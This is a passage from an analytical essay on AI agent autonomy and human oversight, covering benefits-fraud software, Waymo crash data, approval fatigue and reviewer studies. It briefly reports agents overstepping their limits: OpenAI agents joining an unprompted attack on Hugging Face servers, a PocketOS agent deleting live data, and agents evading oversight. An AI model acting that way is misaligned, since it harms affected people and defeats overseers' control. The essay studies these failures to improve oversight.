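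Michigan's agency is a small example of the same incentive. Its consultants, CSG, advised it to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. CSG also advised that an examiner review each recommended decision. The agency instead let the software make decisions by itself, without staff who might have hesitated to find fraud.

An army is harder to replace with AI than a benefits office. No country has enough armed robots to police a hostile population, and people still maintain the machines that exist. But AI may reduce the number of helpers a ruler needs long before it removes the need entirely, particularly in surveillance, where software can read far more messages than any secret police could read by hand. A would-be dictator also has no clear advantage if several companies and countries have AI systems of similar strength. This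 protection weakens if one group gets far ahead, or if the people trying to seize power already run the state.

AI systems may also be unreliable for someone plotting a coup. Developers train many of them to refuse illegal requests, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want them to refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order. The evidence so far is mixed. In the Hugging Face case, most of the OpenAI agents that had spent long enough on the message board joined an attack they recognised as unethical, but nobody at OpenAI had ordered it. A plotter would welcome the agents' willingness to join but worry that they acted without orders. A government could also train its own models without these refusals.

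An AI system that always obeys its operator is less likely to escape human control, but it would also serve a dictator well. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore argue for limits on operators too, such as having several parties share oversight of the most powerful systems and running independent checks for hidden loyalties.

### Decisions that computers shouldn't make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that some work should stay with people even if machines could do it well. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing,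 which takes judgement that comes from living a human life. He concluded that computers should not be given tasks that demand wisdom, or replace people where respect, understanding and love are central to the work. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we can't tell a computer, but Weizenbaum thought the question missed the point. McCarthy criticised the book as moralistic and vague.

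One way to make the claim less vague is to ask what would be missing even if the machine performed at least as well as the person.

A program that sentenced as accurately as a good judge still could not be held accountable for the sentence. A defendant facing ten years in prison has a claim to hear reasons from someone who understands what prison is, and whom the public can question and remove. But if the program halved wrongful convictions, requiring human verdicts would preserve that accountability while sending more innocent people to prison. Weizenbaum's argument is strong for sentencing, where there is often no single correct answer, and weaker for questions of fact, on which a court could hear the program's findings as evidence. It hardly matters whether a program issues a parking fine, provided the driver can appeal to a person.

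Some of a carer's tasks, such as lifting someone out of bed or reminding them to take a pill, matter mostly for their results, and some people would be less embarrassed to have a machine wash them. But a lonely woman who enjoys her carer's visits values the fact that somebody has chosen to spend time with her, and a machine can't provide that however well it talks. Alston makes a more modest version of this claim, that compassion is probably indispensable for at least some people on welfare. The difficulty for Weizenbaum is that the alternative to a machine may be no visitor at all. Refusing the machine then doesn't get her a human carer, although accepting it may make it easier for a council to cut the number of carers it employs.

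Much of a benefits officer's job is arithmetic, and a computer that pays a standard benefit on time treats claimants better than an office with a three-month backlog. It makes sense to let software approve claims but require a person to decide before anyone loses money or is charged with fraud, because a mistaken payment costs the state some money, while a mistaken accusation can lead to the claimant losing their home. Michigan has since adopted part of this rule, with a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. A person can also take account of circumstances that Alston found digital systems often ignore, such as a claimant missing an appointment because a child is ill.

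MiDAS also shows a gap in Weizenbaum's position. An examiner who had to follow the agency's logic trees was calculating as mechanically as the program and could reach the same false finding. Keeping the decision with a person protects the claimant only if that person has the time, information and authority to reach a different answer.

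## Whether more autonomy always means more risk

Weizenbaum wanted to keep certain jobs away from machines, however well they did them. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), four researchers at Hugging Face, would instead limit how autonomous an agent can be, whatever its job. They argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control a user gives up to an AI agent, the greater the risks to people. If that were true of every use, a deployer could judge an agent by its level of autonomy without looking at what it does.

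### Five levels and fourteen values

Mitchell and colleagues sort agents by how much of a program's course the model decides. A shop's email assistant could sit at any of their five levels:

- As a simple processor, the model summarises each complaint, and nothing else in the program depends on its summary.
- As a router, it decides whether a complaint goes to billing or to repairs.
- At the tool-call level, it picks a function that the developer wrote, such as an order search, and fills in the details.
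- As a multi-step agent, it also decides which function to use next and when to stop.
- As a fully autonomous agent, it writes new code and runs it.

The researchers then gathered descriptions of agents from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values and judged how each one changes from level to level. They conclude that risk grows with autonomy for nine values, including safety, security, privacy and accuracy, and that it may or may not grow for the other five. In the October 2025 revision, four of those five are assistiveness, efficiency, relevance and sustainability, but the fifth is equity in the main text and humanlikeness in the summary table. Assistiveness can bring both benefit and harm because an agent that needs less guidance can help a blind user get around a busy building, and can also replace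 an employee.

So even on their own analysis, more autonomy doesn't increase every kind of risk. They argue that the risks that do grow include the worst ones, since a safety failure can kill people and a security failure exposes everything the agent can reach. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy to set against these harms, and recommend semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

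The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not counts of accidents. The rated systems also differ in authority as well as autonomy. In the summary table, the fully autonomous agent has unrestricted access to data and no working security boundaries, while the simple processor has strictly limited access and strict security boundaries. Any program with unrestricted access would be dangerous, even a fixed script with a bug, so some of the rise in risk across the table comes from the wider permissions.

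The definition of full autonomy also differs between the table and the text. In the table, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code, while in the text it must be able to do so "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents routinely write and run code, often in a workspace whose limits their users have set. Rejecting full autonomy as the table defines it would therefore mean rejecting a large and mostly useful class of products, whereas the text's definition covers only agents that can go past the limits people gave them.

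### Why risk usually rises

When a clerk approves every payment an AI agent proposes, a bad payment goes out only if the agent makes a mistake and the clerk misses it. Without the clerk, the agent's mistake is enough for it to go out.

Mistakes also build on one another. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 98% of the time, and every step relies on the earlier ones. A ten-step job then comes out right about 82% of the time, and a fifty-step job only 36%. A person who corrects the work every ten steps can stop an early mistake from spoiling the rest of the job. Agents can also correct themselves, for instance by testing code they have just written, so they often do better than this calculation suggests. But few jobs outside programming come with a test that an agent can run.

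Exposure to attack also grows. Mitchell and colleagues point out that at their first four levels, the developer controls the code an agent can use and can, for example, block all contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may open a channel that nobody thought to block, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used.

### When removing the person lowers the risk

An autonomous system may have no way to cause harm. For example, a program can play a million games of chess against itself overnight with nobody watching, and at worst it will play badly.

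Even where mistakes matter, a person can add more of them than they remove. Let m be the share of decisions the machine gets wrong, c the share of those mistakes that a reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrules. The reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only if

m × c > (1 − m) × f

A reviewer who catches 80% of a machine's mistakes and wrongly overrules one in 500 of its correct decisions would cut a 2% error rate to about 0.6%, but would raise a 0.1% error rate to about 0.22%. Some mistakes do more harm than others, however. A bank might sensibly keep the reviewer even in the second case, because a payment wrongly held back does less damage than one wrongly sent.

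Driving offers the most evidence on this point. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021):

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Do the rest and watch the road |
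| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road constantly |
| 3 | Drives itself in set conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in set conditions and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

Engineers call the set conditions the operational design domain. It might include certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather.

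Risk does not necessarily rise with each level in this table, because levels 2 and 3 depend on people who have little to do until something goes wrong. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people using an automated car in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 300 metres in ten seconds. A level-4 car avoids this handover, but its makers have to make sure it can handle every situation that can arise on its streets, or at least stop safely.

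There is also little sign that partial automation makes driving safer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with level-2 systems. In 2024 it reported finding little evidence that the systems prevented crashes. Nobody has compared level-3 and level-4 cars on the same roads over enough miles to show which is safer, so the claim that the halfway stage is worse remains an inference from how people take over driving.

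### The robotaxi record

Waymo runs level-4 taxis with nobody at the wheel, and its researchers have published comparisons with human drivers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. After 7.1 million driverless miles, they found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). A second paper covered 56.7 million miles and separated eleven types of crash. Waymo's summary of it gives reductions of 92% for crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% for those that injured cyclists and 96% for injury crashes at intersections.

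The latest figures, on Waymo's safety page, use the same methods and run to June 2026. By then the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 95% figure rests on small numbers, as it implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

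The comparison group is people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, on roads other than freeways. Waymo takes their crashes from police records and adjusts for its own cars spending more time in busy districts, where people crash more. It also allows for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the results show that Waymo's cars are safer than the traffic around them, which is a lower standard than being safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says a fair comparison with sober, attentive drivers is hard because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

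The percentages also depend on how dangerous the local driving is. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate was 6.71 in San Francisco but 2.49 in Los Angeles, so Waymo's rate was 90% lower in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, which would mean only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. The company does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths.

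Outside researchers find a smaller but still large advantage. Jang reports that Teoh and colleagues (2026) at the IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had police-reportable crashes 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas and years. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

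Jang's single-author preprint also shows that empty cars make the injury figures look better. About half of the driverless crashes in federal records involved a robotaxi with no passenger. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, against 66% of comparable human ones, but the driverless share rises to 44% when only cars with passengers are counted. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo answers, with good reason, that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened also fell by 82%. Sending an empty car to collect a passenger does spare a driver from injury, but that is not evidence of how well the car drives.

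Jang found that automated cars in rear-end crashes hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind, while human drivers hit and were hit equally often.

Regulators have nevertheless found a serious fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 occasions on which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, once while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 for a software fix. In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations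 since March. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, is also investigating the school-bus incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school.

Crash statistics miss most of this because they leave out cars that pass a school bus and hit nobody. American school transport officials estimate that human drivers also illegally pass school buses tens of millions of times a year. But those drivers make the mistake individually and for different reasons, whereas thousands of robotaxis run the same software, so they can all have the same fault and can all get the same repair, if it works.

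In at least one case, a remote worker contributed to the problem. According to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a digest of press reports, a Waymo car correctly stopped behind a school bus in January 2026, then drove on after a staff member mistakenly gave it the all-clear.

These results apply to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general. Under the stricter of Jang's two definitions of driverless operation, 455 of the 456 crashes he compared with human ones were Waymo's. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran cars at the same level of automation in the same city, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that they crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet, and California suspended the company's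 permit. Waymo's record may not hold elsewhere either. Analysts point out that its cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and none of its five areas gets much snow.

### What it costs to withhold autonomy

Keeping a person in charge also leads to deaths, but these are harder to see because nobody traces them to the decision not to use a machine. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017), of the RAND Corporation, modelled the effects of allowing self-driving cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average driver, compared with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The earlier date saved more lives in most of their scenarios, sometimes hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

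The model's conclusion depends on cars that keep improving and a public that keeps accepting them. Cruise's case shows how public acceptance can fail. The company stopped all its driverless services after the San Francisco accident, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis a year later. A careless early launch may therefore lead to more deaths than a short delay, even if the cars are already better than the average driver.

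Delay matters most in emergencies. When someone's heart stops, their chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% for each minute before a defibrillator shocks it, unless a bystander gives chest compressions. Public defibrillators analyse the heart rhythm and allow a shock only if the patient needs one. Some then ask the rescuer to press a button, and others shock without it. Because the machine makes the diagnosis, a passer-by with no training can save a life. Waiting for a doctor to confirm the diagnosis would cause the delay the machine is meant to avoid. The decision is serious and hard to undo, but it is the only kind the machine makes, and the machine makes it well.

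Software updates can lead to harm whether they wait for a person or install automatically. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread across more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals in Britain, although Microsoft had released a patch for most of the affected systems two months earlier. Automatic updates would have protected the many organisations that hadn't installed it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that installed itself automatically and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which staff had to repair by hand. Requiring someone to approve each update would have slowed the damage, but so would sending the update to a few thousand machines first, which keeps most of the speed of automatic updates. Limiting how many machines one mistake can reach often slows work less than having a person approve every decision.

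### Other places to draw the line

Mitchell and colleagues note that some researchers think building fully autonomous agents would teach us about human intelligence, or that such agents could make up for human error. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can, will help to end hunger or slow climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over a system like that. This answers the hope for benefits reasonably well, since most of the benefits don't seem to need an agent that can exceed its limits. It answers the point about human error less well, because people who keep control can still use it badly.

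Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, agree with the conclusion but define full autonomy differently. They use an older scale on which a level 1 system pursues the objectives it is given, a level 2 system also adapts to changes around it, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. Full autonomy means level 3 without responsible human oversight. A coding agent that writes whatever programs it likes to finish its user's task is therefore fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition but not by this one. The second definition fits the fear of losing control better, but it is difficult to apply. For example, the Hugging Face attackers were pursuing the objective they had been given, a high score, but by means that nobody had given them.

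Adewumi and colleagues also write that lethal weapons at only level 2 could threaten humanity's existence if nobody responsible oversees them. That is hard to dispute, but it means the weapon's authority to kill matters more than its level of autonomy.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) avoids this difficulty by grading autonomy separately from efficacy (how far a system can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and the range of its tasks. Singapore's IMDA similarly separates autonomy from the range of possible actions. Neither scheme directly refutes Mitchell and colleagues, who could reply that companies usually increase all of these together. This is largely true of the market, since customers who want an agent to work alone generally also want it to do more, but a deployer need not follow the market.

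### The claim with everything else held equal

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. It can send up to 5,000 dollars at a time and can't recall a payment. If nothing else changes, letting it pay without a clerk's approval is riskier when the clerk would prevent more loss than they cause through delays and wrong refusals. It is safe to assume the clerk would do so for most office agents in 2026, because those agents still make mistakes that a person would notice. If PocketOS's agent had asked someone for permission to delete the live data, that person would surely have refused.

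Changing the agent's authority can easily outweigh this effect. If the clerk catches 80% of bad payments, the company loses an average of 1,000 dollars on each bad 5,000-dollar payment the agent prepares. If the agent works alone but can send no more than 50 dollars, the company loses at most 50 dollars on each bad payment. The loss would also be smaller if the bank could recall a payment within a day and somebody checked the account during that day.

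When an action can't be undone and would be catastrophic, even a very low error rate is too high for a machine acting alone. Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people found the error only by checking one warning system against another. A machine with the authority to retaliate would have had to be right every time, whereas a robotaxi only has to be at least as safe as the driving it replaces.

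All of this assumes that an agent's authority stays within the limits its deployer set. An agent that can write and run code beyond those limits can extend its own authority, as the agents that reached Hugging Face's servers did, and nobody can then predict how much harm a mistake would do. Mitchell and colleagues therefore have good reason to oppose agents of that kind, but it doesn't follow that a robotaxi in a mapped district would be safer with a passenger ready to grab the wheel.

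## Whether human oversight makes autonomy safe

Most AI agents at work today depend on human supervisors, who may be no better placed to prevent mistakes than a robotaxi passenger with a hand near the wheel. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in and 74% relied mainly on people to judge the results. This supervision makes the agents safer only if people notice mistakes and can act on them.

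### Approving, watching and auditing

A company whose agent pays its suppliers could have a clerk approve each payment before it goes out. The clerk could instead watch the payments and step in if one looks wrong, or an auditor could check the records afterwards. All three arrangements need time, information, skill and the power to refuse, but in different forms.

| | Approving each action | Watching and stepping in | Auditing afterwards |
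|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to examine every request | Constant attention, and a gap between the warning and the harm | Enough to find a fault before losses mount up |
| Information | What the action will do, and why the agent proposes it | What the agent is doing now | Complete records that the agent can't alter |
| Skill | Judging a single action | Taking over the job at short notice | Working out what happened |
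| Power to refuse | Freedom to say no, even if it causes delay | A stop control that works | Authority to reverse the action and change or withdraw the agent |

Only approval can stop the first bad payment, but it takes more work with every request. Watching takes less work per payment but fails when the machine is faster than the person, as it was at Knight Capital. An auditor can check a small sample carefully in little time. Suppose the agent makes 400 payments a day, of which 4 are bad, and the auditor checks 20 at random. The chance that she sees at least one bad payment is about 19% on any one day and 64% over five working days. She will probably find a recurring fault within a week or two, but 20 bad payments will have gone out by the end of the first week. Auditing therefore suits mistakes that the company can reverse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervision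 while an agent runs, because some of its mistakes are harmful or irreversible and no test beforehand can cover every sequence of actions it might take.

A human reviewer's power to reject a system's decision is easy to overlook. Michigan's benefits examiners lacked this power because they had to follow the same rules as MiDAS. Reviewers can also lose it in practice under pressure, as when a clerk stops delaying payments because a manager complains about every delay.

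### Why people make poor supervisors

The problem is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at factories and aircraft in which a computer ran the normal process and a human operator had to take over when something went wrong. Studies of vigilance had already shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. People who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get that feel.

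Operators lose skills they don't practise, and they need those skills most when the process is already behaving strangely. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

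Bainbridge pointed out that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check them. She called this task impossible, because it is hard to see how human judgement that wasn't good enough to make the decisions can pick out the wrong ones. Her conclusion is too strong for many AI agents, since checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Anyone can see that an agent has booked a flight for the wrong day, but mistakes in a 2,000-line program are much harder to find.

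When an agent stops to ask for approval, no one has to watch a screen, so the half-hour limit matters less. Reviewers are still prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine the evidence less closely. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviews the research and describes two forms. A nurse makes an omission error if she overlooks a sick patient because the ward alarm stayed silent, and a commission error if she follows the alarm when the patient's condition plainly contradicts it. Training and explicit instructions to verify the system don't remove the bias. Police officers in London, for example, judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

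Complacency is the related habit of checking a system less because it has worked well so far. This is partly reasonable, since an agent that has been right 500 times probably needs less checking than a new one. But those successes are weaker evidence once the developer replaces the model or the agent encounters an unfamiliar kind of task.

People also overrule systems that are right. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often detained defendants whom a risk-scoring program had recommended for release, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. But staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

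### How well people catch agents' mistakes

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic gave a rate of 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because most requests are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which is more suggestive of fatigue, though people may also have more opinions about a plan than about a single command.

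Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and the command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

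The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, which it used to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

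Researchers without a product to sell have found similar weaknesses. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short programs with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, although the researchers had told them that the checks covered only the basics. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. They spent about 11 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 6 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Advanced programmers caught 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

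Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether an obvious failure makes people more careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

How well people catch an agent's mistakes also depends on how its work is presented. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged answers from an agent that browses the web. They spotted between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers, depending on how the screen summarised the agent's work. A flowchart of its steps did worst, because people accepted a wrong answer if the steps looked sensible. The researchers' improved display, tested with another 12 people, helped them find errors faster but did not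 make them meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight consists of theory or artificial tasks like these. The share of mistakes that a company's own staff would catch may therefore differ from the 14% and 39% found here. But in all three experiments, people missed a large share of mistakes, and in two of them, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed any.

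### One reviewer and 400 requests

Suppose a reviewer must approve or refuse 400 requests in an eight-hour day, and 4 of them are bad. If she does nothing else, she has 72 seconds for each. She approves 97%, like the users of Claude Code, and refuses 12. Her approval rate doesn't show how many bad requests she catches, because the 12 could include all of them or none. If she refuses at random, she catches 3% of the bad ones on average, or about one every eight working days.

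Now suppose she catches 80% of the bad requests among the first 100, but the rate halves with each further hundred, to 40%, 20% and 10%. If the bad requests are spread evenly over the day, she catches 37.5% of them. If she performs like Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of the bad requests among the first 50 and 5% among the rest, she catches 6.5% overall.

The company could instead use software to pick out 40 suspicious requests for her and let the other 360 through. The software is imperfect and catches only 3 of the 4 bad requests.

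| Reviewer | Requests she sees | Bad ones among them | Catch rate | Bad requests caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, and never tires | 400 | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| Careful, but tires | 400 | 4 | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| Careful, sees fewer requests | 40 | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Like Anthropic's testers | 400 | 4 | 6.5% | 0.26 |
| Like Anthropic's testers, sees fewer requests | 40 | 3 | 17% | 0.51 |

The careful reviewer catches more bad requests when she sees a tenth of all requests than when she sees every one, even though one bad request never reaches her. For her, the software is worth using if it sends her more than about 47% of the bad requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a coding agent's requests and similarly finds that once reviewers tire, the safest share to send them is below 100%. This result comes from a model, not a trial with people, and it would not hold if the requests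 the software missed were the most harmful ones.

Even with fewer requests to review, an inattentive reviewer still lets through about 3.5 of the 4 bad ones, and her employer might not find out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who review them, and warns that it can begin long before any failure reveals it.

### Rules that require a person

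Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to take part in them. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can comply by having someone click "approve". Others require that officials be able to depart from the algorithm's advice, or that oversight be "meaningful", without defining the term.

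Green objects that people mostly can't do what these rules ask, and that the rules make things worse. Putting an official nominally in charge lets a government adopt an algorithm that it wouldn't trust to run alone. When the algorithm does harm, the official takes the blame instead of the managers who chose it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. Green argues that if the court didn't trust the scores, it should have kept them out of sentencing until they improved.

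Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, which nobody can check when they are made. It is much easier to judge whether an agent should delete a company's live database. The lower error rate in the MiDAS cases that involved people also suggests that even weak oversight may be better than none. But rather than leave algorithms unsupervised, Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval for that justification. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the institution, because an individual reviewer can't choose how many cases arrive each day.

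### What would make control meaningful

The principle of "meaningful human control" arose in the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that any autonomous system must meet to be under such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that people can always trace an outcome to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its use.

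Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A public defibrillator can meet both, because it delivers a shock only when the patient's heart needs one, and its makers understand that rule and are accountable for it. The tired reviewer's agents meet neither. If she doesn't read a bad request, her reasons for refusing it can't stop it, and although her name is on the approval, she didn't understand what she was approving.

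The tracking condition is hard to apply when people's reasons conflict. A company may want its agent to settle complaints quickly while customers want them settled fairly, and the condition alone doesn't determine whose reasons should take priority. The tracing condition is meant to help close the responsibility gap, but an institution could try to satisfy it by naming its most junior employee, which is what worries Green. The tracing condition is a useful safeguard only if the person named had the time, information, skill and power to prevent the harm.

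### What makes oversight work better

People may oversee an agent better when it interrupts them only for a good reason. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, gave 450 people an agent that took part in a group chat for them, and some versions of it knew things they wanted to keep private. Some participants had to approve every message and some were never asked. The rest had risk-contingent autonomy, in which the agent asked for approval only when a second model detected sensitive information. In that group, 68% correctly identified whether the agent had leaked something, against 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who were never asked. They also felt more in control than the people who approved every message. With at most 150 people per group, a gap of six points could easily be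 due to chance. The detector also missed about 16% of the disclosures, which the agent then sent without asking. Still, the result suggests that asking people less often needn't make them less vigilant.

Which actions should need approval depends on the use, but how approval is requested always matters. IMDA advises organisations to keep requests short and make the risk clear. It suggests letting people edit a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it, and requiring a written reason before anyone decides on a high-risk action. Deployers also need to work out how much review their agent requires, and they can't tell this from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

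IMDA also recommends that organisations audit their reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. A reviewer who approves each request within two seconds is probably not reading it. But as the example of the 400 requests shows, a good reviewer of a good agent can have the same approval rate as a careless reviewer.

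A company can estimate how many bad requests a reviewer catches by planting fake ones. It could insert 4 a day among her 400 requests, make sure they trigger no real action, and tell her straight after each one whether she caught it. After 25 days it would have 100 results, enough to estimate her catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. The feedback might also keep her alert, though if the findings of Dissanayake and colleagues hold more widely, the effect wears off quickly. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting it. Telling the reviewer which requests were tests once she has answered should reduce that problem.

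Some limits work even if nobody is paying attention. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. Before each month's run, the human resources director decides which records the agent may use and sets the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits, and the agent never receives employees' salaries or bank details. This description comes from the company itself, but the design uses human judgement sensibly, because the director makes one considered decision a month instead of hundreds of hurried ones. The limits can't catch a wrong payment that falls within them, so somebody still has to check the results.

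People also need a way to stop an agent, which is harder once it has started other programs or passed work to other agents. In the Hugging Face case, other agent activity continued inside OpenAI's network for days after the attack ended. A stop switch must stop everything the agent has started. It should also record what is finished, because otherwise a restarted payment agent may pay the same suppliers twice. Staff should practise using the switch, for the same reason Bainbridge wanted operators to train on simulators.

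Sometimes software, rather than a person, should stop an AI system. Claude Code's automated check pauses the agent and prompts the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is present. IMDA similarly recommends refusing an action by default when no supervisor is available. Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft can't shut down in flight. She wrote that a failure that unfolds within seconds requires a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system.

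## Why assess each use, and what that can miss

Bainbridge's advice not to build a system whose failures nobody can contain makes sense only for a particular job, because the same general AI model can order a canteen's vegetables or renew patients' prescriptions. Some regulators approach agents job by job. Singapore's IMDA revised its framework in May 2026 after comments from more than 60 organisations, and the first of the framework's four parts is still to assess and limit risks upfront, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

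### What counts as one use

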